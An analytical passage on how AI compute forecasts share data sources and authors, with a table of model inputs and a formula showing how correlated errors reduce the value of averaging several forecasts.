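Cross-validation works only if the forecasts can be wrong in different ways, and many compute forecasts share data. This problem predates AI forecasting. AI Impacts compared four long-run studies of computing prices and found that two used the same dataset, collected by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both studies gave a tenfold gain about every five years, but their agreement adds little evidence because they share data.

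The table lists the main inputs to the forecasts and models described so far.

| Input | Trend forecasts | GATE | Davidson's model | Supply studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | Often Epoch's 4 to 5 times a year, but not in Cotra's forecast | Results from the model, with starting values chosen by Epoch | Davidson's rates in 2023, Epoch's in the 2025 re-run | Epoch's trend sets the target in the Epoch and EPRI studies |
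| Hardware progress | Older price surveys for Cotra | H100 price and research returns from Davidson | Davidson's estimates | Chip specifications and efficiency trends, often Epoch's |
| Algorithmic progress | Hernandez and Brown for Cotra, often Epoch since | Epoch's calibration | Davidson's rate in 2023, Epoch's in the re-run | Not needed |
| Compute for full automation | Cotra's estimates | Cotra's estimate | 10³⁶ FLOP, lowered in the re-run | Not needed |
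| Distance from first to full automation | Not needed | Davidson's FLOP gap | Davidson's FLOP gap | Not needed |
| Limits on supply | Rarely included | Adjustment costs and a physical limit | Limits on the shares of spending and chips | Utilities, chip makers and industry analysts |

The authors overlap as well. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Edu Roldán and Jaime Sevilla, whom Epoch AI lists as contributors to GATE, also wrote Epoch's 2024 study of limits to 2030. Anson Ho helped to calibrate GATE, led a study of algorithmic progress and co-wrote the essay on lead times. EPRI wrote its power forecast with Epoch. Because of this overlap, the same judgement about an uncertain number can enter several models, though that doesn't make any of the work wrong.

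The compute-slowdown paper is a less obvious case. Whitfill and colleagues note that their estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5 times a year, closely matches the one in Ho's study. They used METR's time horizons to estimate the growth in effective compute, then subtracted the growth in physical compute, with both measured in logarithms. The time horizons are separate evidence, but the physical compute figures come from Epoch. If those figures understate the growth in physical compute, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high.

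A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. If n forecasts have equally large errors and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

where σ is the typical error of one forecast. Averaging four independent forecasts halves the typical error. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging reduces it by only 8%, so four forecasts are worth little more than one.

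For example, suppose Epoch has misjudged the size of closed models, and training compute has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 4.5. Extending Epoch's rate for ten years would then give a figure 12 times too high. A trend forecast, the re-run of Davidson's model and the target in a supply study would all contain this error, so they would still agree with one another. The estimates of available power and memory would be unaffected, because they come from utilities and manufacturers.

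GATE and the trend forecasts use similar figures for the cost of computation, but at the start of the simulation, the planner in GATE invests more than 100 times as much as people actually spent at that time. An error in the shared data can't explain most of that gap, so the gap must come mainly from how the model sets investment and from its assumptions about AI's value.
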